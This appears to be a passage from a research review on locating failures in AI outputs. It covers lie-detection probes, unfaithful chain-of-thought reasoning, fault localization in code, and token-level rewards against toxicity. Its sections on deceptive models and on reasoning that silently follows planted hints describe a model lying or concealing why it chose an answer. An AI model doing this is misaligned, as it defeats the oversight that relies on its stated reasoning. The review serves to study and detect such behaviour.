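Success at detecting one kind of lie often doesn't carry over to another. Moustafa and colleagues trained probes separately on fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, and tested them on four datasets from Liars' Bench. No type of training data was best on all four datasets, and a mixture of all three types was never best. They used only 1,000 training examples and did not test the differences for statistical significance, so the exact ranking means little.

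*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) compares probes trained with different pairs of instructions. Each pair has one instruction to be honest and one to be deceptive, and the probe is trained on the same factual statements following each. The researchers wrote 23 pairs for particular behaviours, such as bluffing, concealment and lying under pressure, and 34 pairs that were more general. Across 2,000 probes on Gemma-2-9B, the choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, while the layer, the training facts and the choice of tokens each explained less than 3%.

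With the standard instructions, the average AUROC on ten datasets was 0.689. The best single probe raised it to 0.721, and choosing the best specialized probe for each dataset raised it to 0.797. The largest gain was on a set of lies told under pressure about facts the model knew, where instructions about that kind of lie raised the score from 0.374 to 0.697. But the researchers picked each specialized probe after seeing all the scores on that dataset. The best of 23 probes will look better than the standard one partly by luck, so 0.797 is an optimistic estimate of the score from choosing in advance.

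Probes trained on part of a dataset and tested on the rest scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. The activations therefore contained enough information to separate the lies from the honest answers in almost every dataset, but this information differed between datasets. Some of it may have concerned features of the dataset, such as who denies knowledge and who claims it, rather than lying itself.

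## Unfaithful reasoning

Looking for a decision to deceive in a model's written reasoning, called its chain of thought, makes sense only if that reasoning accurately describes how the model reached its answer. A chain of thought is faithful if the steps it states produced the answer. If the model settled on the answer for some other reason and wrote the steps to justify it, the chain of thought is unfaithful, even if every step is true.

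Unfaithfulness is therefore a relational failure, but it depends on what happened inside the model, which a reader can't look up.

### Faithful, correct and supported by a source

Faithful reasoning can be wrong, as when a model takes 7 times 8 to be 54, writes this down and uses it to reach its answer. Reasoning can also be valid and lead to the right answer but be unfaithful, as when a model copies the answer from a leaked answer key and then writes a derivation.

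"Faithful" can also mean faithful to a source document, and a reader can usually mark where reasoning is unfaithful in this sense. *GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026) collected reasoning about passages that models had to rely on. A step is unfaithful if it contradicts the passage or claims something the passage neither states nor implies. For example, a passage might say that everyone who fishes in a lake has a licence, and a step might conclude that everyone with a licence fishes there.

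Annotators agreed well on which steps were bad. Working in pairs, they labelled 2,044 steps from 437 traces (complete chains of thought) with a kappa of 0.82, even though the researchers had chosen traces on which automated judges disagreed. Checking only the final answer would often have missed the problem, because 49.5% of the traces with a bad step still reached the correct answer.

A step can pass this test and still be unfaithful to the model's process. It may quote the passage accurately even though the quotation did not affect which answer the model chose.

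### Hints that models do not mention

Nobody can read a model's whole decision process, so researchers add one influence that they know about and check whether the model mentions it. Young's *Lie to Me* (2026) traces this design to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), in which Turpin, Michael and colleagues added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer attributed to an authority. They found that these features changed the models' answers but didn't appear in the explanations. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues tested reasoning models with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

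Young repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight models and 498 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered a question without a hint and then with a hint towards a randomly chosen wrong answer. The hint counted as influential if the model switched to that answer, which happened 10,276 times. Young then used two methods to check whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint. The first searched for telltale words such as "professor" and passed only the remaining cases to a panel of three language models. The second asked Claude Sonnet 4 whether the reasoning depended on the hint.

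| Hint | Acknowledged (keywords, then panel) | Acknowledged (Sonnet 4) |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| Metadata lists this answer as the key | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorized access | 88.4% | 79.4% |

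The keywords probably explain the gap for the professor hint. If a model mentioned the professor's opinion in its chain of thought and then claimed to reach the same answer independently, the chain of thought would pass the keyword check. Words can show that a model mentioned a hint, but they are much less reliable evidence of whether it gave the hint as its reason.

The results also depend on the model and the wording. Sonnet judged that the 12 models acknowledged between 39.7% and 89.9% of influential hints. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, compared with 39% in the earlier study. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement.

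When a model does not mention the hint, its response may contain no bad step to mark. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) gives an example in which Llama-3.1-8B first answers an algebra problem with E, which is wrong. When the user suggests B, the correct answer, the model writes a coherent derivation of B and never mentions the suggestion. A reader who saw only the second response would find nothing to correct.

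The fault is that the response leaves out why the model chose B. A checker can't find this omission by comparing the response with a list of known facts. The only sign of it is that the model gives a different answer to the same question without the hint.

That sign is not very reliable for individual responses. Angdembay and colleagues collected 185 cases in which Llama failed a problem, received a hint and then gave the correct answer without mentioning the hint. When they posed the same problems again without a hint, the model solved 59% of them. So some of the switches would probably have happened without the hint, and in those cases a chain of thought that left it out could be accurate.

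### Unfaithful or only incomplete

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that an unmentioned hint shows only that an explanation is incomplete. A model's computation is spread over many components at once, so any account in sentences has to leave most of it out. They expected that a model which had merely left out the hint would mention it in some other attempts. If n sampled responses switch to the hinted answer and c of them mention the hint, the chance of at least one mention among k of those responses is

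faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k responses from n. With a hint from a professor, this reached almost 0.9 for Gemma-3-4B at k = 16, but stayed below 0.5 for two Llama models. With hints in metadata or in the formatting, extra samples barely helped any of the three.

A high faithful@k is weak evidence about any single response. A model that mentions the hint in only 13% of its responses would score about 0.89 at k = 16. Zaman and Srivastava acknowledge the concern that the measure picks out favourable runs, and reply that this would make the score grow similarly with k for every kind of hint. But the score would stay nearly flat for a hint that the model almost never mentions, so the difference between hints doesn't rule out the concern.

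Their second test is more informative about where the hint's influence lies. They took reasoning that the model had written with the hint but without mentioning it, and gave it back to the model with the hint removed from the question:

indirect effect = P(hinted answer | original question, reasoning written with the hint) − P(hinted answer | original question, reasoning written without it)

This effect differed reliably from zero for the professor hint in all three models on all three datasets. Part of the hint's influence therefore passes through the written reasoning, even though the reasoning doesn't mention the hint.

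However, text can influence an answer without being a faithful account of how the model reached it. An argument that the model constructed to reach the hinted answer would also push it towards that answer, as would a final sentence that names the answer. The test also doesn't show which sentences influence the answer. *Thought Branches* suggests that a hint could produce an obviously bad argument, change how the model frames the question at the start, change how it weighs the evidence near the end, or add a slight bias throughout. Only some of these effects would leave a sentence that a reader could mark.

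### Asking people to judge the whole trace

Hint experiments work only when researchers have planted the influence. In *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) instead asked people to judge ordinary reasoning. The questions cover logic, common misconceptions, algebra and biology, and the responses come from Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The version that Angdembay and colleagues analysed has about 1,300 labelled traces.

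The instruction sheet told annotators to judge whether the reasoning is "consistent, transparent, and causally aligned with how the answer is reached", not whether the answer is correct. They could label a trace faithful, unfaithful or uncertain. When they labelled a trace unfaithful, they also gave a reason and named the steps most responsible. The researchers grouped the reasons into eight signs of unfaithfulness. The most common were skipping a necessary step (24%) and explaining mainly the chosen option while neglecting the others (20%).

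The two annotators reached a kappa of 0.81 to 0.97, depending on the subject, measured after they had discussed their differences, checked each other's labels and discarded the cases they could not resolve. It therefore doesn't show how often two people would independently reach the same verdict.

The published examples suggest that the marked steps locate unfaithful reasoning only roughly. In one, the model has to choose an ethnic group where people love dancing, and it compares the options and picks the Irish. The annotators marked five of the seven steps, commenting that the model seemed to be using post-hoc reasoning. In another, the model reasons that "coma" comes from a Greek word for deep sleep and therefore did not originally stand for a phrase. The annotators marked three of the eight steps for overturning earlier reasoning without explanation, although the conclusion seems to follow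 from the word's origin.

Automated judges also did better with the whole trace. Shen and colleagues compared a judge that inspects each step with one that evaluates the trace as a whole. The whole-trace judge had the higher F1 score in 14 of the 16 combinations of model and subject, and its average across all 16 was about 8 points higher. Some of this advantage comes from the judges having to answer different questions. The step judge penalized errors, even though an honest mistake is not unfaithful reasoning.

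### Removing one step at a time

Another way to test a chain of thought is to remove its steps one at a time and measure how much the model's confidence in its answer changes. FaithCoT-Bench includes such a score for the two open models. For a trace of T steps that ends in the answer a,

score = (1/T) Σ |P(a | all steps) − P(a | all steps except step i)|

Angdembay and colleagues found that faithful traces usually scored lower than unfaithful ones, with an AUROC of 0.349 against the human labels. Faithful traces should have scored higher, because if the stated steps really produced the answer, removing one should affect it.

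Their explanation is that a model which really solved the problem can work out a missing step again. Removing a step might lower its confidence only from 0.95 to 0.90, for a score of 0.05. As with the two insults, removing one piece has little effect if what remains is enough. A model that wrote a justification for an answer it couldn't derive may depend on every line, so its confidence might fall from 0.95 to 0.55, for a score of 0.40.

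The average scores fit this explanation. Traces that were both faithful and correct averaged 0.230, while the other three combinations averaged between 0.371 and 0.405. The score also ranked traces wrongly in a separate test with hints, with an AUROC of 0.389 for Llama and 0.251 for Qwen. However, the faithful traces in that test all came from problems the model had solved without help, so low scores were to be expected. The test supports the explanation but adds little independent evidence about faithfulness.

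### Correct and incorrect answers

Angdembay and colleagues compared the step-removal score with several other signals. One used an older language model to count the steps that did not follow from the question and the earlier steps. Another used only whether the final answer was wrong, which requires an answer key and so is not a practical detector. They also gave GPT-4o-mini the question and the whole response, without the correct answer, and asked it to rate unfaithfulness from 0 to 100. These are the AUROCs against the human labels:

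| Signal | All answers | Correct answers | Incorrect answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step removal, as intended | 0.349 | 0.333 | 0.470 |
| Number of unsupported steps | 0.569 | 0.626 | 0.541 |
| Number of steps | 0.575 | 0.622 | 0.547 |
| Answer is incorrect | 0.696 | – | – |
| Whole-trace judge, same traces | 0.771 | 0.832 | 0.635 |
| Whole-trace judge, all labelled traces | 0.782 | 0.830 | 0.679 |

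The first five rows use 633 traces from the two open models, and the last uses 1,303 traces from all four. Counting unsupported steps worked no better than counting all the steps, and the proportion of unsupported steps was no better than guessing. A stronger model might check the steps more accurately, but this result doesn't support the idea that unfaithful traces contain more unsupported steps.

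Checking only whether the answer was wrong picked out the traces labelled unfaithful better than any signal except the judge, because 69% of those traces ended in a wrong answer. This advantage disappeared when the researchers analysed correct and incorrect answers separately. On incorrect answers, only the judge did reliably better than chance, and it did much worse than on correct ones.

The judge may have treated bad reasoning as a sign of unfaithfulness. Its ratings also predicted whether the answer was wrong, with an AUROC of 0.684. Using bad reasoning as a sign would help when a set contains both correct and incorrect answers, but not when the task is to tell an honest mistake from a justification that also contains mistakes. GPT-4o-mini is far weaker than current models, so we can't infer much from the exact scores about how well a judge could do now.

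### Whether human labels can be the ground truth

All these comparisons treat the human labels as correct. But Shen and colleagues write that the model's internal reasoning path cannot be observed, and their annotators relied on visible signs instead. Lv, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Faithful Reasoning Processes with Spatio-Temporal Latent Dynamics for Large Language Models*, distinguish causally faithful reasoning, which reflects the computations that caused the answer, from observably faithful reasoning, which is logical, grounded in evidence and consistent with the answer. People who read a trace can judge only whether it is observably faithful.

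An annotator's label can differ from the actual faithfulness of the reasoning in either direction. Llama's derivation of B shows no obvious sign of unfaithfulness, so an annotator would probably label it faithful. A model that jumps to a conclusion may have written down everything it did, but an annotator would mark the jump as a skipped step.

Annotators may also have been influenced by whether the answer was right:

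| | Labelled faithful | Labelled unfaithful | Share unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 682 | 107 | 14% |
| Incorrect answer | 281 | 233 | 45% |

Models may really be less faithful on questions they can't answer. But Angdembay and colleagues think the annotators could probably see which answers were correct. The four-way code behind this table also depends on correctness by design. They found the same pattern with a separate yes-or-no label, but this is only partly reassuring because that label also comes from the benchmark's human annotations, and any influence of correctness on the annotators would affect it too.

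The labels also changed between versions. The benchmark's paper reports 185 unfaithful traces with correct answers, while the later release has 107, despite containing more labelled traces. The share of unfaithful traces with wrong answers rose from 52% to 69%. With changes this large, the high kappa is not enough to show that the labels are stable.

A probe trained on hint experiments should also work on human labels if both measure the same property. Angdembay and colleagues trained probes to separate hint-induced answers from ones the model had reached without help, then tested them on the human labels. For Llama, the AUROC averaged 0.616 across layers on incorrect answers and 0.555 on correct ones, and only the first was statistically significant. For Qwen, both averages were below 0.5, although probes trained on logic questions instead of mathematics did slightly better than chance on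 incorrect answers. By this test, the two kinds of label overlap at most weakly.

The probes did even worse when trained on unfaithful examples that the researchers created by telling a model the answer and asking for a justification. These probes easily recognized other examples made the same way, but they did not reliably detect what annotators had called unfaithful.

Other researchers avoid human labels by building tasks in which the output shows which intermediate calculations the model must have done. But *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that the "ground truth" in such work, as in expert labelling, is specific to particular tasks and constructions. A detector that does well on one of them may not recognize unfaithfulness elsewhere.

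### Separate scores for a step and a trace

Some of this difficulty comes from giving one label to a trace in which some parts may be faithful and others not. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, define local scores for each step and for the answer, and a global score for the whole trace. A language model first identifies which earlier steps are needed to justify each step. The method then measures how the tested model's predictions for that step depend on the earlier text. Let S_i be the dependence on the steps that justify step i, and let E_i be the extra dependence on other earlier steps:

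local unfaithfulness of step i = E_i / (E_i + S_i)

global unfaithfulness = Σ E_i / Σ (E_i + S_i)

The sums include the final answer. If a step depends 0.8 on its justification and 0.2 on unrelated earlier steps, its local score is 0.2. The global score is an average of the local scores, weighted by how much each step depends on earlier text, so one very unfaithful step can make little difference to the global score.

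Liu and colleagues tested the scores by giving a Qwen model private information and telling it not to reveal this in its reasoning. In one condition they gave it the answer from its own earlier response and said that an expert considered it correct. In another they gave it an outline of intermediate goals. The average scores, in percent, were:

| Dataset and score | No private information | Private answer | Private outline |
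|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, answer | 3.1 | 5.0 | 3.4 |
| Mathematics, global | 17.7 | 17.2 | 18.9 |
| Questions about several documents, answer | 5.5 | 7.7 | 6.1 |
| Questions about several documents, global | 26.0 | 24.2 | 32.8 |

The private answer raised the answer's score but not the global score, while the outline mainly raised the global score. This is evidence that unfaithfulness can affect different parts of a trace, and that a single global score can miss it when it is concentrated in the answer. However, most of the changes are small. Because the scores measure dependence on earlier written steps, they also capture a direct influence from the prompt only if it changes how the model uses those steps.

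Neither score was consistently related to correctness. Incorrect responses tended to have higher global scores on two mathematics datasets but lower ones on the questions about several documents. In FaithCoT-Bench, however, human labels of unfaithfulness are strongly associated with wrong answers. The models and tasks differ, but the contrast adds to the suspicion that annotators were partly judging the quality of the reasoning.

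A high local score also identifies a step without showing what is wrong with it. The step may be true and follow from earlier steps, and score high only because the model also relied on text that the justification doesn't need. Rewriting that step might not make the reasoning more faithful.

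## Subtle bugs in code

Researchers can label bugs more reliably than unfaithful reasoning because they can run a program and compare what it does with what it should do, whereas they can't look up how a model reached its answer. The code that needs repair is often far from the evidence that something is wrong, unlike an insult, where the offending word is also the evidence. A fix may change only one character, while the only sign of the bug is in a specification, another file or a customer's complaint.

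### Two small bugs

Suppose a shop gives 10% off orders of 100 items or more, and a model writes this function:

```
def total(price, quantity):
    if quantity > 100:
        return price * quantity * 0.9
    return price * quantity
```

An order of exactly 100 items gets no discount. Changing `>` to `>=` fixes this, and so does changing 100 to 99, so even a one-token bug can have two equally good repairs. Neither token looks suspicious. The same function would be correct if the shop's rule were "more than 100 items", so the bug is localized in the code but also depends on the rule.

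In another program, only the owner of a file should be able to delete it:

```
def delete_file(user, file_id):
    file = find_file(file_id)
    file.delete()
    record_deletion(user, file_id)
```

Each line works correctly, but none of them checks that the user owns the file. The missing check could go before `file.delete()`, inside the `delete` method, or in the code that calls `delete_file`. If the calling code already makes the check, there is no bug, so a reviewer who sees only these four lines can suspect a problem but can't confirm it.

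### How much code a repair changes

Collections of real bugs usually include the developer's fix, which gives a rough idea of how many bugs sit in one place. Shi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *HAFixAgent*, sorted the fixes in two widely used collections:

| Developer's fix | Defects4J (854 Java bugs) | BugsInPy (501 Python bugs) |
|---|---|---|
| One line | 20% | 16% |
| One block of several lines | 16% | 25% |
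| Several blocks in one file | 50% | 40% |
| Several files | 15% | 18% |

Only 35% of the Java fixes and 42% of the Python fixes form one continuous span, but the separate blocks are often close together. *How Far Can We Go with Practical Function-Level Program Repair?* (2024) divides 665 Defects4J bugs into 522 that need changes to one function and 143 that need changes to several. Since only 301 Defects4J fixes are a single line or block, at least about 220 of the single-function bugs must need several separate edits, so a function is a better unit than a span for many of these bugs.

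Some fixes only add code, as the permission check would, so the original program has no faulty line to mark. This is true of 28.9% of the Defects4J bugs and 12.6% of the BugsInPy bugs. Among Defects4J fixes that consist of one block of several lines, the share is almost half.

The size of fixes varies across other collections. In *BUGSPHP* (2024), 92% of the fixes in the test set change one file and 68% change ten lines or fewer. SWE-bench Pro, which selects long tasks, averages 107.4 edited lines across 4.1 files, according to *A^2Agent* (2026). A few very large fixes can raise this average, so it is a poor guide to the size of a typical fix.

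### Finding the lines to change

*Large Language Models for Fault Localization* (Xiao, Gong and colleagues, 2025) tested whether four models could identify the buggy lines in a Java file. An answer counted only if it named exactly the right set of lines. The best model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, succeeded on 52.9% of attempts with small programs containing human-inserted bugs. On real bugs from Defects4J, it succeeded on 4.6% of attempts, or 17.9% when it also had the bug report.

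With the bug report, Gemini's chance of being exactly right at least once in ten attempts fell from 46% for files with one buggy line to 11% for files with two and 0% for files with four or more. The drop is partly because the scoring gives no credit for partly correct answers. On average, 41% of the lines Gemini named were buggy, and it found 33% of the buggy lines.

These models are well behind current ones, and stronger reasoning models were already doing better. In *Exploring the Potential and Limitations of Large Language Models* (2025), OpenAI o3 and DeepSeek-R1 consistently beat smaller models at finding faults in beginners' programs. But in larger projects, it remained difficult to locate the small units of code that needed changing. *SHERLOC* (2026) describes a system that ranked a correct file first for 84% of the issues in SWE-bench Lite, a set of problem reports from Python projects.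 At the level of code chunks, the system found only 39% of what the developers had changed.

Current models are good at naming the right function if they have a bug report. Warrier, Sankaran and White (2026), in *CuraLoc*, tested GPT-6 Astra on 454 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Its first guess covered the whole fix in 304 of them (67%). But 119 tasks require changes to more than one function or class, so a single guess could not cover the whole fix. On the other 335, the first guess succeeded 91% of the time. Warrier and colleagues note that a different correct fix might change different code, so some apparent misses may be reasonable answers.

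A model can locate a bug correctly without understanding it. If a user reports that login fails, a model can pick `auth/login.py` without reading it. Chen, Lao and colleagues (2026), in *What File-Level Hits Hide in Bug Localization*, trained one version of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to choose files from their names alone and another that also saw the first 50 lines of each file. The two versions picked the right file almost equally often, 55.7% and 57.0% of the time. When the researchers replaced the names with meaningless identifiers, the scores fell to 0.3% and 39.7%.

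File names therefore played much the same role as telltale words in a word-count baseline. Not every model had this weakness. When models could search the project and open complete files, the meaningless names sharply reduced GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy, but the accuracy of the stronger gpt-6.1-sol stayed steady.

### A location without a description

An experiment by Lieret, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-sweep*, separates knowing where to make a repair from knowing what is wrong. They collected 4,068 bugs that developers had later fixed in 100 software projects, and asked coding agents to find and fix as many as they could. With no further information, the best agent, GPT-5.6 Sol, fixed 4.7%. For 20 of the projects, with 684 bugs, they also tried giving the agents hints:

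| Information given | Fixed by GPT-5.6 Sol | Fixed by GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8% | 2.0% |
| Files to change | 11.0% | 4.8% |
| Exact lines to change | 19.2% | 10.7% |
| Bug reports | 75.3% | 36.8% |
| Bug reports and exact lines | 78.1% | 43.8% |

Sol fixed less than a fifth of the bugs when it was given the exact lines where the developers had made their repairs, but three-quarters when it was given bug reports describing the faulty behaviour. Adding the lines to the reports raised the result by only 2.8 percentage points. Handling many bugs in one run explains some of the difficulty, because Sol fixed 39.2% with the exact lines when each bug had a separate run, but that is still only about half its result with the reports. The comparison is imperfect because a bug report may also name the function at fault.

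Reading the right file often wasn't enough either. By its 140th action, Sol had read 18.5% of the files that needed changes, but had fixed every known bug in only 1.7% of them. People had overlooked these bugs too. The lines had already gone unchanged for a median of 481 days, and the fix came a median of 293 days after that. These scores may understate what the agents found, because fixing a real bug that nobody had reported earns no credit.

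Lieret and colleagues also had a language-model agent look for evidence that each bug's behaviour was wrong. For all but two of the bugs it labelled, the agent found evidence elsewhere in the project, such as documentation, data types, existing tests or the behaviour of similar code. The exceptions were a race condition, in which the result depends on accidental timing, and a read beyond the end of a block of memory, both of which are undesirable in any program.

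This probably overstates how often a reader needs the rest of the project. A reader might have recognized a crash as a bug without the documentation that confirms it, and 22% of the bugs are resource or runtime failures. On the other hand, the researchers had already discarded 40% of the candidate bugs because the project alone did not clearly reveal them. Recognizing those bugs would have required information from outside the code.

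### Vulnerable functions out of context

Security researchers have often ignored this dependence on context. *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (Risse, Liu and Böhme, 2024) reviewed 81 papers on detecting vulnerabilities with machine learning. In 88% of them, the task was to decide whether a function contains a security flaw from that function alone.

Two security researchers examined 300 functions labelled vulnerable, 100 from each of three popular datasets, and found that only 151 were. The datasets had labelled every function that a security patch changed as vulnerable, but a patch may change a function just to pass along a new argument. The location of an edit is therefore an unreliable guide to the location of a fault.

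Identifying any of the 151 vulnerable functions as vulnerable required information from outside the function. One function divides by `num_splits`, so it crashes if the calling code allows that number to be zero. The researchers also took 90 functions labelled secure and, for 82 of them, invented a context that would make the function vulnerable.

This is a strict standard. A reviewer who hadn't seen the callers could reasonably flag the division as risky, and many developers would want a check there anyway. But that reviewer couldn't say whether the actual program was vulnerable, which is what the classifiers were supposed to determine.

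Risse and colleagues then trained a classifier on word counts alone. The table gives its F1 scores next to those of the best published methods. The "flag everything" column is calculated from the share of functions labelled vulnerable.

| Dataset | Labelled vulnerable | Flag everything | Word counts | Best published method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 4.5% | 0.09 | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| Devign | 47.9% | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
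| DiverseVul | 5.4% | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.48 |

Only 39 of the 100 BigVul functions that the researchers checked were really vulnerable, so a classifier that reproduces the labels this well must be relying on something besides the vulnerabilities themselves, perhaps the style of code that appears in security patches. The BigVul result therefore doesn't show that vulnerabilities have a recognizable vocabulary.

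The Devign score is close to the best published one, but flagging every function would score slightly higher. Accuracy is more informative on Devign. Word counts reached 63% accuracy, compared with 52% for always answering "secure", so they carried a weak signal. On DiverseVul, they had almost no advantage over flagging everything. These results don't support treating vulnerabilities as failures that sit in particular words.

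### Comments attached to code

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a model based on GPT-4, to review short programs. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each bug as if they had caught it in a review. The contractors also rated critiques that quoted passages of the code and commented on each. The researchers used these ratings to train CriticGPT to write such critiques.

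Contractors agreed more about which of two critiques was better when the code contained an inserted bug than when it was an ordinary ChatGPT answer with a low rating. They had a description of the inserted bug, and they agreed most on whether a critique mentioned it. Much of the higher agreement may therefore come from knowing what to look for, rather than from inserted bugs being easier to locate.

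Inserted bugs are also more likely to sit in one place, because someone created them by editing a passage. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that real bugs can be spread over many lines, a case they did not investigate.

CriticGPT caught more inserted bugs than the contractors did. On errors that ChatGPT had made naturally, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. But critiques with more comments tended to include more invented problems as well as more real ones. Useful comments on particular lines also did not give contractors a reliable way to judge a whole program. In a separate experiment, an early critic gave them no significant help in choosing which of two solutions to a difficult programming problem would pass its tests.

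Agents have since taken on much larger tasks. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that they can replace human reviewers, partly because the best agents had resolved more than 70% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified by late 2025. Those tasks start from a report of the problem, while a reviewer has to notice problems that nobody has reported. SWE-sweep tests whether agents can do this, and even the newer GPT-5.6 Sol did badly. The benchmark is harder than ordinary review, though, because agents must search an entire project, averaging 292,000 lines, while a reviewer usually reads one proposed change.

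### Tests and proofs

Tests and machine-checked proofs can show that a program is wrong or right without locating a fault. Let P(x) be what the program does on input x, and let R(x, P(x)) mean that this meets the requirement. Then

tests pass if R(x, P(x)) holds for every input x that someone tried

a proof shows that R(x, P(x)) holds for every allowed input x

Neither condition refers to a line of code, which is particularly useful when the bug is an omission. For example, a test in which a stranger tries to delete someone's file fails if the permission check is missing, and passes once a developer adds the check in any of the three possible places.

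Tests can miss a bug that affects only inputs nobody tried. The discount function gives the right price for 50 items and for 150, and only a test with exactly 100 reveals the bug. A proof avoids this problem because a separate program checks every logical step, and no valid proof could show that the faulty function gives a discount on 100 items.

Both methods still depend on the requirement being right. If a developer writes the requirement as "more than 100 items", the faulty function will pass every test based on it, and someone could prove the function correct. If the requirement for `delete_file` never mentions ownership, a proof will not reveal the missing ownership check.

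Testing the whole program also catches repairs that interfere with each other. SWE-sweep counts a bug as fixed only if the hidden tests for that bug and the project's original tests all pass at the end. In the runs that Lieret and colleagues analysed, 28 repairs worked at some point but no longer worked at the end, after the agents had made further edits. Labelling each edit when the agent made it would have missed these failures.

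A failed test does not show where the fault is, but comparing which lines run in failed and successful tests can help. A common formula, called Ochiai, gives each line the score

suspicion = f / √(F × (f + p))

where f and p are the numbers of failing and passing tests that run the line, and F is the total number of failing tests. Suppose the discount function has ten tests: four with fewer than 100 items, five with more, and one with exactly 100, which fails. All ten run the faulty comparison, so its score is 1/√10, or 0.32. The last line of the function runs only in the failing test and the four with fewer items, so it scores 1/√5, or 0.45. The formula ranks a correct line above the faulty one.

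Such rankings can still be useful. When Shi and colleagues gave a repair agent based on DeepSeek-V3.2 the lines that developers had changed, it produced patches that passed all the tests for 522 of the 854 Defects4J bugs. When they gave it the ten most suspicious lines from the Ochiai formula instead, it still did so for 466. On BugsInPy the drop was much larger, from 373 to 209 of 501 bugs. Tests can also help a model find the code responsible for a reported bug. *IssueExec* (2026) describes a system that links the bug report to tests, then uses those tests to find the code. With GPT-4o, it found 41% of the functions that needed changes with its first guess, compared with about 29% for the best earlier method.

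## Rewards for tokens and segments

A low score for a whole response doesn't show which part is at fault, but training from preferences still has to turn that score into changes in the probability of individual tokens. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. Rewards for single tokens or sentences could make it easier if the failure is in a particular part of the response.

### One slur in a hundred tokens

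Suppose a model writes a 100-token response in which the 40th token is a slur, and a reward model scores the response −1. Let π(y_t | x, y_<t) be the probability the model gave to token t after the prompt and the earlier tokens, and let ∇ log π be the change in the model's parameters that would make this token more likely. The simplest training method, a plain policy gradient, changes the parameters in proportion to

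sequence-level update = R(x, y) × Σ ∇ log π(y_t | x, y_<t)

With R = −1, this pushes down the probability of all 100 tokens. If each token has its own reward r_t, the update becomes

token-level update = Σ G_t × ∇ log π(y_t | x, y_<t), where G_t = r_t + r_{t+1} + … + r_T

G_t includes only rewards from token t onwards, because a token can't affect what came before it. With a reward of −1 on the slur and 0 elsewhere, G_t is −1 for the first 40 tokens and 0 for the last 60, so the 39 tokens before the slur are also penalised, even if the label is perfect. Using r_t instead of G_t would penalise only the slur, but the model would then not learn to avoid an earlier phrase that led to it.

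These unfair penalties mostly add noise. If the choice between "big" and "large" doesn't affect the score, the model gets penalties for both words in proportion to how often it uses them, and over many samples the two effects cancel. A sequence-level reward can therefore teach a model to avoid slurs, but it may need many more samples.

PPO, the most common algorithm for this kind of training, also lets a reward fade with distance. A reward that arrives k tokens later counts for (γλ)^k of its value, where γλ is usually a little below 1. With γλ = 0.95 and no further correction, the weights on four of the tokens would be:

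| Token | Plain, one score at the end | Plain, penalty on the slur | PPO, one score at the end | PPO, penalty on the slur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30th | −1 | −1 | −0.03 | −0.60 |
| 40th (the slur) | −1 | −1 | −0.05 | −1 |
| 70th | −1 | 0 | −0.21 | 0 |
| 100th | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

If the only score comes at the end, the last token would get about 22 times the slur's penalty. PPO corrects for this with a value model, which predicts the final score from the text so far. If the prediction drops from −0.1 to −1 when the slur appears, the slur gets a penalty of 0.9, even though the score comes 60 tokens later. Counterfactual rollouts estimate the same kind of drop by sampling, so a good value model would assign the penalty to the commitment point, which may come before the slur. Rewards for smaller units should help most when the value model has not yet learned to predict the score, because it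 can't yet place the penalty correctly.

### Fine-grained human feedback

Wu and colleagues ran the founding experiment on such rewards, Fine-Grained RLHF, in 2023. They scored each type of error over a set unit of text: sub-sentences for irrelevance, repetition and incoherence, sentences for factual errors, and the whole response for missing information. They chose the two smaller units after two workers each annotated the same 300 responses. The workers seldom agreed on the exact boundaries of an error, but they agreed reasonably well on which sub-sentences were irrelevant and which sentences contained a factual error.

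A separate reward model R_k scores each type of error k, and the last token of a segment receives that segment's reward:

r_t = Σ_k w_k × R_k(x, y, segment of type k that ends at t)

The weights w_k set the importance of each error type. The full formula also includes a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

In the cleaner of the two experiments, GPT-2 continued prompts that tend to elicit toxic text, and the toxicity classifier Perspective provided the reward. One version used Perspective's score for the whole continuation. The other rewarded each sentence by how much it changed the score. The sentence rewards add up to the whole-text reward apart from a constant, so the two versions differed only in how they distributed the reward across the text.

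| Model | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 before this training | 0.192 | 9.58 |
| One reward for the whole text | 0.130 | 11.75 |
| A reward for each sentence | 0.081 | 9.77 |

Toxicity here is the highest score among four continuations, averaged over prompts. Sentence rewards reduced it much further and harmed the model's fluency less. This is good evidence that reward placement matters for toxicity, although the same classifier provided the reward and measured the result. The continuations were at most 48 tokens long, so each had only a few sentences to reward separately.

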